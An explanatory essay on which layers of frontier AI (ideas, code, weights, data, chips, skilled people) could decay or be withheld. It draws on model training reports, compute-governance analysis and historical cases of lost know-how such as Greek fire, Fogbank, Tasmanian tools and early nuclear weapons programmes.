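# Which Parts of Frontier AI Could Be Lost or Withheld: Ideas, Code, Weights, Data, Chips and Skilled People

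## The six layers and the tests applied to them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce more of it, a fragment at a time. Developers have extended them to write software, search the web and carry out long tasks. Six ingredients, or layers, go into such a system: ideas, code, model weights, data, chips and skilled people.

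Governments have begun to restrict parts of this technology, chiefly by controlling chip exports, and some people want restraints that go further and last longer. Whether a restraint could last depends on the layers, which differ in how long they survive and how easily they can be copied. Chips eventually fail and engineers retire, but a published method survives as long as any library keeps it. Anyone can copy a file in minutes, far faster than anyone could build a second factory.

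### One training run, from method to weights

The leading companies publish little about how they build their best models, so a smaller, fully documented model is a better guide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The larger model has 32 billion weights, well short of the frontier, but building it involved all six layers.

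The model is a transformer, a design first published in 2017 that relates each word in a passage to the words before it. The team worked out its training recipe (which text to use when, how much to adjust the weights) on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the larger model. Separate programs carried out the main training, the later stages, the removal of duplicate documents and the testing. These programs depend on PyTorch, a free software library that other people maintain.

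The main data collection holds 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and similar sources. For the later stages, the team added worked examples and practice tasks, many of them mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check.

Training is a loop. The program sends the chips a batch of about 8 million tokens, and the chips calculate a prediction for each next token and measure the error. The program then adjusts all 32 billion weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The main stage repeated this more than 650,000 times. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. That comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP for 32 billion weights and the main stage's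 5.5 trillion tokens.

One H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the institute used, would need about 32,500 days (89 years) for this at the reported speed. The institute ran 512 of them for nine and a half days and 1,024 for another 35, or about 40,700 chip-days in total. If the reported speed is typical of the whole stage, roughly a fifth of the machine time went on crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble.

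Dealing with that trouble takes people. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of how large runs fail and recover, treats interruptions as normal in training at this scale. It cites the example of Solar Open, a model of 102 billion weights. Programs competing for the same files delayed the start by more than eight hours, and going from 16 machines to 60 cut throughput by over a fifth until engineers retuned the system. Even a publicly funded run needs many people. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Swiss model of 70 billion weights, lists a core team of 17 and some 85 other contributors, advisers and leads.

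The last nine days of the Olmo run were spent on post-training, which turns a predictor of text into a system that answers questions and works through problems. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the theory is less developed for this part of the work, so the staff relied heavily on experiment to find the best settings. For one stage, they ran four versions side by side, on 256 chips each, with a different size of adjustment in each, and compared the results. The whole run took about 56 days, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $2.75 million. That price leaves out the research behind the recipe, so it is the cost for a team that already knows how to do the work.

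Training produces a file of 32 billion numbers, called weights, which takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A short program and suitable chips are enough to run the file as a working model. Running the model is called inference, and it requires neither the training data nor most of the chips used in training.

The staff contributed both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, such as a bread recipe, is what people can write down, store and pass on as text, diagrams or files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has fully written down, such as knowing by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. It passes mainly between people who work together.

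*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a larger run, training a model of 550 billion weights, in which the error twice began to climb when it should have been falling. Near 8 trillion tokens, the staff traced the fault to a change they had made for speed: the program was adding up certain corrections in a shorter number format, and the smallest contributions were lost to rounding. They returned to an earlier saved copy and restored the longer format. Near 16 trillion tokens the error climbed again, and they never found the cause. Going back to about 15 trillion tokens and immediately starting to shrink the adjustments kept the run stable, so they did that and cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens.

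Now that the remedy has been published, another team can try it on the first day. Experience in choosing what to try when nothing explains the fault is harder to write down. One account of one run isn't enough to show how much of that experience a newcomer would need, or how quickly they could make up for it by trial and error.

### From three ingredients to six

An older and better-known list, the AI triad, has three entries: computing power (or "compute"), algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan set it out in 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year. Engineers filtered almost a trillion words down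 to about 540 gigabytes of text and ran the training on high-performance computers for days.

The triad explains well why AI improved, but it is less useful for asking what could disappear, because "algorithm" covers things with very different lifespans. Buchanan describes GPT-3 as a clever algorithm with 175 billion learned parameters. That phrase includes three layers: an idea, which anyone can read about; a program, which stops working when the software it depends on changes too much; and a file of weights, which its owner can delete. The triad also leaves out people, although they appear in the example as "the engineers".

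*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) partly fixes this by adding human capital as a fourth input, which the other three all require, and by treating the trained model separately, as an output. It still counts source code as part of algorithms. The two are worth separating when considering loss, because a method can remain known after every program that implements it is lost.

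### Five tests

A layer is perishable if it becomes lost or useless after some time without maintenance, use or replacement, and the test is how fast this happens. A sourdough starter, for example, dies within weeks or months if nobody feeds it, while a neglected cast-iron pan may last a lifetime or more.

A layer is copyable if others can reproduce it cheaply without taking anything from the holder. A recipe card passes this test because photographing it costs almost nothing and leaves the card in place, but an oven fails because a second one costs as much as the first. Even very large amounts of text are copyable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes, roughly the capacity of one large hard drive.

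A layer is excludable if a holder or a government can in practice prevent others from having it. Layers of the same system may differ in this respect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most models that people call open are only "open-weight", meaning that the developer publishes the weights for download but discloses very little about the training data.

Detection is separate from exclusion. Inspectors can use aerial photographs to find swimming pools in gardens, but not memory sticks in drawers. A rule against possessing something is hard to enforce if inspectors cannot tell who has it.

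The remaining test is how long a lost layer would take to rebuild, which more money cannot always shorten. The time depends heavily on what else has survived. If somebody deleted every copy of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model and touched nothing else, the institute could train one of similar ability in about two months. That estimate would be of little use if the chips or the people who know the recipe were also gone.

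### Three ways to lose a capability, and two things to lose

A household may stop driving for different reasons. Its car may have stood in a barn until the engine seized, a court may have taken the keys, or the family may have decided to cycle and left the car in the garage with a full tank. The first household needs a mechanic and parts before it can drive again, the second needs the court to change its mind, and the third could drive this afternoon.

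Frontier AI could become unavailable in the same three ways. Decay through neglect means a layer deteriorates because nobody maintains or renews it. Withholding by decision means a holder or a government keeps a layer from others, as the United States did in October 2022 when it barred sales of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. Non-use means people who could use a layer choose not to. The Apertus team did this on a small scale. Many website owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, and the team applied requests recorded in January 2025 to older collections as well, leaving out text it could have used. Another developer with the same collections could still train on that text.

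Prolonged non-use can lead to decay, just as a car that nobody drives eventually seizes up. On its first day, a moratorium on training does not change what people are able to do. Whether it does after twenty years depends on which layers decay in the meantime and whether anyone quietly maintains them.

The effect of a restraint also depends on whether it acts on a stock, such as the chips now in data centres, or on the flow that renews it, such as the output of the factories. When only the flow is cut off, the existing stock can still be used for a while, and anyone who expects the cutoff can stockpile beforehand. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that China stockpiled chip-making equipment and materials before controls it expected.

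Data has a flow too. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA added 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, with a cut-off in September 2025. Without such additions, the older collection would still work but would contain nothing about newer software. Skilled people train their successors, but Sastry and colleagues describe how this flow could shrink. Professors leave universities for companies partly because the companies have the chips, which leaves fewer teachers for the next generation of researchers.

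### The case for compute as the controllable layer

The most developed comparison of the layers comes from the same paper, and it gives a clear answer. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the best point at which to govern AI, because training the most capable models depends on it and because four properties make it easier to control than the other inputs. They rate each input, and the trained model, on a three-step scale:

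| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A large cluster of chips is physically detectable. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and sits in a building that satellites can photograph. Excluding people from using chips is also simple in principle, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect anyone else, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Data and algorithms have what the paper calls the "copy problem". Once a file is out, taking down the original does not remove the copies. The paper's example is the US government's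 failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are also easy to count and their specifications are measurable, so regulators can set numerical thresholds. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about a hundred times the main stage of the Olmo run. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the production of advanced chips.

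These ratings are judgements, and the paper describes how they might fail. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images do not show whether the machines inside are training a model or serving web pages. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, they will no longer need a large, visible cluster. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit on computation will miss more and more of the systems it was meant to cover. The paper also acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of computation, biases the analysis towards concluding that compute matters.

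Inference is a bigger obstacle to lasting restraint. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so controlling chips limits the training of new models much more than the use of weights that have already spread. The paper's summary groups data, algorithms and trained models together as easy to share and hard to control. But the table rates only algorithms "low" for excludability. Data and trained models get a "medium", which leaves a determined owner slightly more room to keep them secret than the summary suggests.

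Two of the four properties, detectability and excludability, match tests described above. The other two are that chips can be counted, which makes detection more useful, and that the industry is concentrated, which makes exclusion easier and rebuilding slower. The comparison does not measure decay. That is reasonable in a paper about governing an active industry, but a restraint meant to last for decades also depends on how long existing chips keep working and whether anyone still knows how to use them.

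## How technical know-how has been lost

People have several times lost the ability to make things that their predecessors made routinely. The cases are few, and the most famous is poorly documented, but together they give a fair idea of what has to go wrong before a skill disappears. Studies of shipyards and an aircraft factory add measurements, which the historical cases lack, of how quickly a workforce gets worse at work it has stopped doing or does less often.

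### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s onwards through a bronze tube called a siphon. It helped save the capital, Constantinople, from Arab fleets. The chronicler Theophanes, writing in the early ninth century, credited it to Kallinikos, a craftsman who had fled from Syria.

The Byzantine emperors let very few people know how to make Greek fire. In a tenth-century manual of government, Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for the weapon and to say that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor. The historian Alex Roland, in *Secrecy, Technology, and War* (1992), argued that the state also divided up the knowledge, so that someone who understood one part of the system did not understand the rest. That would explain what happened after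 a Bulgar army took the town of Mesembria in 812. According to Theophanes, the Bulgars captured 36 siphons and a stock of the liquid, but no source records them using either.

Keeping a method secret from enemies also makes it easier to lose by accident. When only a handful of people know it, each death removes a large share of the knowledge, and nobody outside the group can replace it. Mentions of Greek fire become rare in the twelfth century, and the accounts of the crusaders' capture of Constantinople in 1204 do not describe the defenders using it. Nobody knows when the last person who could make it died. The main ingredient was probably crude oil from seeps around the Black Sea. The empire had lost its hold on that region by then, so the makers may have run out of oil before anyone forgot the recipe. Because the recipe was kept secret, its disappearance is hard to study.

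The exact recipe for Greek fire appears to be lost, but people can still produce a similar weapon. In the early 2000s John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, and his colleagues built a siphon, fed it with heated crude oil and produced a jet of flame about ten metres long or more. They could not prove that the Byzantines had used the same method. By then nobody needed the original weapon, because armies had used other flamethrowers for decades.

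### Fogbank

The second case is recent and much better documented, although the material involved is secret. Fogbank is the code name of a substance in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that an official once described it to senators as "interstage material". Outside experts therefore think it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb.

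The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for the original W76 warheads, the last of which was built in 1989. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the production line. It had no plan then to refurbish the W76, so this was a reasonable way to save money. Only a pilot plant remained, which could make small quantities for tests.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a programme to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years, which required new Fogbank. The fullest official account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that the NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who understood the process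 had retired or left.

NNSA saw the danger and drew up a plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, use the pilot plant for trials in the meantime, and look into a substitute material that would be easier to make. Little of this went as intended:

- The agency dropped the substitute almost at once. It was confident of making Fogbank because it had made it before, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. (In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA called assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" often wrong.)
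- Staff ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, when the money went to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004, and they learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did fewer trials than planned.
- The new plant was due to start in March 2005. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the builders underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. A dispute about safety rules added to the delay. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning.

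In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which gave the material priority at the laboratories and factories, but still missed its September 2007 target date for the first refurbished warhead.

A 2009 article in the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's own journal, summarised by The War Zone, gave the explanation. The staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the material they made was too pure. The old cleaning step had left an impurity in the material that the warhead needed, and the modern step removed it. Nobody had written this down in the 1980s because nobody knew it then. Once the staff understood what the impurity did, they changed the process to keep it in the finished material.

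NNSA was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008 and completed the first refurbished warhead that September, a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby and its technicians in practice. Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the $23 million twice.

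### Did the agency lose the recipe?

GAO reported that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". In its formal comments on the classified version of the audit, NNSA told GAO that it generally agreed with the report. Eight months later, in August 2009, the agency denied the finding in a set of questions and answers, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make Fogbank, and had met only the difficulties to be expected when starting up a complex process. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work.

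Much of this disagreement is about what "recipe" means. The recipe survived in the narrow sense that the agency had some records and its staff rebuilt a process from them. But GAO has the stronger argument on the practical question, because competent staff followed that process and did not produce usable Fogbank, so the recipe was missing something.

The term "tacit knowledge" does not fully cover what was missing either. A retired technician might have remembered how the mixture should look or which valve tended to stick, but he could not have mentioned an impurity he had never heard of. The old materials and equipment had supplied it without anyone noticing. In the 1990s the weapons laboratories were trying to preserve what their experienced staff knew, as the Hindustan Times describes in *In the 1990s, US nuclear labs sought to preserve veteran experts’ knowledge*. By 1998 Sandia, one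 of the three design laboratories, had filled more than 870 videotapes with discussions among experienced staff, at a cost of about $4.5 million. Los Alamos had taped only about two dozen panels, and government auditors found no common strategy. Interviews like these can save much of what a process depends on, but only the parts that people know and can put into words.

Critics of the agency doubt that lost knowledge caused most of the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as evidence that poor planning and management did at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and concludes that Fogbank had needed only some renewed emphasis on production. Both groups were arguing against people who used the affair as a reason to design new warheads, so they had a motive to play down the loss. The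 timing does give them some support, since GAO itself observed that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's. Still, better management would mainly have given the plant more time to relearn, and it would have had much less to relearn if it had never stopped production.

### A model of loss from Tasmania

Tasmania, a large island south of Australia, is the standard example of how a skill could fade while people are still practising it, which neither of the previous cases shows. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower, and rising water cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) collects the evidence that their toolkit then became simpler.

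At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago. Fish had probably supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones disappeared from the record by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they recorded only about 24 kinds of tools and equipment. The Aboriginal peoples across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. Stone-working improved slightly during the same period, so a general decline in ability would not explain these losses.

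The anthropologist Henrich asked how a skill might decline over generations even when people copy the best craftsman they can find. In his model, N people learn to make bone tools by copying the most skilled maker of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that expert by α, but results vary through luck and experiment, with a spread of β, so a few learners may surpass the expert. The next generation then copies the most skilled of these learners.

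For the scatter, Henrich used a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak. The average learner therefore ends up at the expert's level, minus α, plus 0.577β. The expert, in turn, was the best of N people, and the best of N draws from this curve lies on average β ln N above the mean (ln is the natural logarithm). Put together, these give the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

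Change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss in copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners, of whom the best becomes the next model. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, and it declines when the number of learners falls below

N = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, from about 616 people for a skill with α/β = 7 to about 4,550 for one with α/β = 9. A group of 5,000 learners could maintain both skills. If rising seas reduced the group to 1,000, the easier skill would keep improving by about 0.5β per generation, while the harder one would decline by about 1.5β. This makes the model attractive for explaining the Tasmanian case, where complex tools disappeared and simple ones did not. The decline can happen without any deaths, because N counts only the people who can learn from the same expert. For example, N halves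 when a group splits into two equal parts that have no contact.

These numbers are illustrations. Archaeologists cannot measure α/β from a bone point, and Henrich acknowledges that the model simplifies by assuming everyone finds and copies the single best maker. The model also describes people who learn by watching. Written instructions reduce α because a learner can reread them instead of depending on one demonstration.

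### The dispute over Tasmania

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the islanders' toolkit may have been good enough. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends much less on the number of people than on the environment, how people move through it, and how badly they would suffer if a hunt failed. On this view, the Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the trouble. Henrich replied the same year that Read had misunderstood the model, which does not deny that the environment affects what people make. Henrich's original paper also contains a partial answer, since other peoples of cool coasts, such as the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, relied on fishing, and the Tasmanians were astonished at how many fish the Europeans caught. But the Tasmanians were also disgusted at the idea of eating the fish, which could fit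 either account.

The evidence for fishing is in doubt. Henrich reports another researcher's argument that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. He answers that the seal bones continue after the fish bones stop, and that his case does not depend on fishing.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticised the theory more broadly in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They argued that comparisons of living and recent hunter-gatherer groups often find no link between population and the complexity of tools, that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeology of Tasmania does not establish the model's account of what happened there. Henrich and co-authors replied that the theory concerns the number of people in contact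 with one another, which a headcount measures badly, and that laboratory experiments support the theory. In one of these experiments, published by Maxime Derex and colleagues in 2013, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players passed on instructions for a simple and a complicated virtual tool, and the larger groups were better at keeping both.

Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded, and Tasmania remains a contested example. The experiments make it plausible that small, isolated groups of learners struggle to maintain difficult skills, but the evidence that this happened in Tasmania is considerably weaker.

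### Forgetting in factories

Factory records allow a more direct measurement. Manufacturers have long known that the labour needed for each ship or aircraft falls as a workforce gains experience. An ordinary learning curve counts every unit ever built as experience, however long ago. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), allowed old experience to fade:

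Experience this month = λ × experience last month + units built

λ is the share of its accumulated experience that a workforce keeps from one month to the next, before new production adds more. A workforce with a λ of 1 forgets nothing, while one with a λ of 0.9 loses a tenth of its experience each month unless new production replaces it. The researchers estimated λ at about 0.75 using data from the American yards that built Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its experience left after a year. The researchers did not find that staff turnover explained the loss.

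A loss of a quarter of know-how every month now looks too high. Peter Thompson used new data on the same shipbuilding programme in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found a much slower rate. His rate is close to the one Lanier Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed's production fell from a peak of about 40 aircraft a year in the mid-1970s to about ten a year soon after. Benkard found that a learning curve without forgetting could not explain how much labour each aircraft took, and he pointed to layoffs and the reshuffling of workers as likely causes of the forgetting.

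| Study | Product | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | about 25% | about 3% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | roughly 4–6% | roughly 50–60% |
| Benkard | Lockheed L-1011 | about 4% | about 61% |

"Experience" in these figures is an accounting quantity that predicts labour per unit, so a yard that has lost half of it can still build ships, but each one takes more labour. A common rule of thumb is that labour per unit falls by a fifth each time experience doubles. By that rule, a year's pause at Benkard's rate of loss would add about 17% to the labour for the next aircraft. Even at the 1990 rate, the next ship would take about three times as much labour, which is expensive but far from impossible.

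The studies also cover factories that kept working, or at least kept some of their people, so they can't show what happens after twenty years, when the last person who did the job has retired. The Fogbank case is closer to that situation, and the first attempts to make it again produced unusable material.

### What the losses had in common

Six conditions recur in these cases: few people hold the knowledge, they keep it secret, the records are poor, nobody practises the skill, an input or supplier is no longer available, and nobody wants the product enough to pay for it. Readers can check any technology against this list.

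| Condition | Greek fire | Fogbank | Tasmanian tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes | Yes, after the retirements | Yes, if Henrich is right |
| Secrecy | Yes | Yes | No evidence of it |
| Poor records | No recipe survives | Few, and one vital fact missing | No writing |
| No practice | Probably by 1204 | From the early 1990s | After a slow decline |
| Vanished inputs or suppliers | Possibly the oil | The plant, and the unnoticed impurity | No evidence of it |
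| No demand | Unclear | Until 2000 | Yes, if Read is right |
| Outcome | Recipe lost, similar weapon built since | Recovered by 2008 | Not recovered before Europeans arrived |

These conditions make one another worse. Thin records do little harm while the people who wrote them are still available to ask, but they matter a great deal after those people retire. Secrecy limits how many people have the knowledge and prevents outsiders from keeping copies. Lost inputs can stop even people who know the process well. This condition deserves the most attention in chip-making, where a few specialised suppliers serve the whole industry. The end of nuclear testing raised the same worries about losing the skill of designing warheads.

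Whether a loss is permanent seems to depend on demand. Fogbank met nearly all the other conditions, but it came back about eight years after NNSA decided that it needed the material. The agency had a large budget and a pilot plant, and the old warheads still contained samples of the material. Lockheed and the shipyards could always build their products, so forgetting raised their costs, but further production could bring those costs back down. In Tasmania, by contrast, bone tools stayed lost for more than three thousand years, either because too few people were left to reinvent them or because nobody wanted them. The exact recipe for Greek fire has never been recovered, but there has been no military reason to look for it since other weapons replaced it.

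None of the lasting losses described here involved a rich state that paid to recover a technique and failed. These few cases cannot prove that this never happens, but they suggest that a restraint relying on knowledge being forgotten would be fragile if people still wanted that knowledge, because those with money would be trying to recover it.

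## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if enough tacit knowledge were lost. A later generation would then have to reinvent them, because the surviving records would not be enough to copy one. They were disagreeing with a group of American defence scholars who had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, as something that nobody can undo. The paper is also chapter 10 of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

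The argument has four steps:

1. Written information is not enough to design and build a working bomb. The work also takes tacit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and skills decay when nobody practises them.
3. If design and production stopped for long enough (the paper suggests two generations), the last skilled people would die without successors, and their knowledge might vanish.
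4. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would still have diagrams and textbooks, but they would have to recreate the missing skill. They would have no reason to expect this to be easier than it was the first time.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the textbooks would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. They also left aside whether such a pause would be wise or likely.

### Learning to build a laser

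The British sociologist Harry Collins did much to develop the idea that technical skill passes mainly through personal contact. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The builders were professional physicists with published descriptions to work from.

Collins reported in 1974 that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had built one, and advice from middlemen who had not was no use. Even good contacts did not guarantee success. One wire in the circuit had to be short, and a visitor who copied the layout of a working laser might get this right before anyone knew that it mattered. Fogbank's original makers likewise could not have written down that the impurity mattered.

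Collins studied only a few laboratories and one device, when the device was new. The need for personal contact may fade as a technology matures. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, Michael Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so new users now only need to learn how to use the machine.

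### What the first bomb-makers underestimated

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, is a test of how far explicit knowledge could go. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea well enough to teach it to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory included 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

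MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this growth to practical engineering. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, but no existing military gun was fast, small and light enough, so the laboratory had to design its own. In 1944 the staff discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun to work. They turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction can grow. The explosives had to be precisely shaped, free of cracks and bubbles, and detonated at almost the same instant.

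This history shows that the physics of 1943 was not enough, but not that everything missing was tacit. Anyone could write down the neutron problem once somebody had measured it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that some of the rest may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

### Trying to copy a bomb

Later programmes are a better test because some began with a working design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a description and a detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it because that was safer than relying on their own design. When their chief designer asked for 70 people, someone questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

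Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The British explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. The team also changed the core of the design, partly because they wanted the crew to finish assembling the bomb in flight and feared that a chain reaction might start during the assembly.

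| Country | What the designers started with | Began | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's description and diagram | 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | Los Alamos veterans and their manual | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | Apparently no foreign design | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Scraps of Soviet data on implosion | about 1955 | 1964 |

All the later programmes took longer than the original. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master implosion. An American official remarked that having a recipe does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try."

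These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because each country had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb, and nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Budgets and urgency differed too, and the Soviet Union was recovering from a devastating war. These foreign programmes' first tests also all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. If bomb-making depended heavily on local craft, newcomers should have failed more often.

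The American laboratory at Livermore, California, opened in 1952 with access to the Los Alamos documents, but its first two bombs fizzled the following year. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the bomb standing. Dennis treats these failures as a sign of missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and had used an untried material, uranium hydride, so the failures also reflect a risky choice.

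The pattern is different for hydrogen bombs, which use a fission bomb to set off fusion. Of the four countries that developed them after the United States, or seem to have, three went from atomic to hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge probably matters more for building a first atomic bomb than for moving on to a hydrogen bomb.

### Judgement and computer codes

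By the 1980s American designers could simulate an explosion on some of the world's fastest computers. Their programs, which they call codes, ran to between 100,000 and a million lines. If these codes had captured everything the designers knew, almost none of that knowledge would have remained tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters.

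The designers said that the codes left out important physics and that using them well took a feel for which results to trust. One said the codes explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Staff adjusted the codes against real explosions and considered a prediction good if the measured energy came within 25% of it. Even a correct prediction didn't prove that the code was right, because several models could fit the same overall result and instruments inside the bomb would have stopped it from working.

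New designers learned this judgement by working beside experienced ones. They needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". By different counts, the United States had only about 50 to 70 fully experienced designers in the late 1980s.

Production also needed judgement. Factories regularly found small scratches on parts. Testing or discarding every scratched part would have cost too much, so they sent reports to the designers, who decided whether each scratch mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. For one metal bond in a cruise missile warhead, inspection by eye was a better test of whether the surface was clean enough than any instrument.

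Some of these designers had reason to stress their own judgement, because they were arguing against a nuclear test ban that threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who supported a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes. That answer is reasonable, but a second problem is that nearly all these people had worked on compact modern warheads, which were designed so close to the limits of what works that small errors could ruin them. Small errors matter less in much of the physics of a large, simple bomb, and a country starting again could choose to build one.

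### Three physicists and a library

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested whether a few capable people could produce a credible nuclear weapon design using only unclassified information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, it picked three young physicists with doctorates because they knew nothing about weapons. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to build the bomb.

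Two physicists began the work in 1964, and the third later replaced one of them. They rejected a gun-type uranium bomb as too easy and chose plutonium implosion. When they needed an experiment with explosives, they described it on paper, and specialists at Livermore worked out what the result would have been. In 1967, after about three person-years of work, they handed in a detailed design. The laboratory judged that a bomb built from it would probably have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

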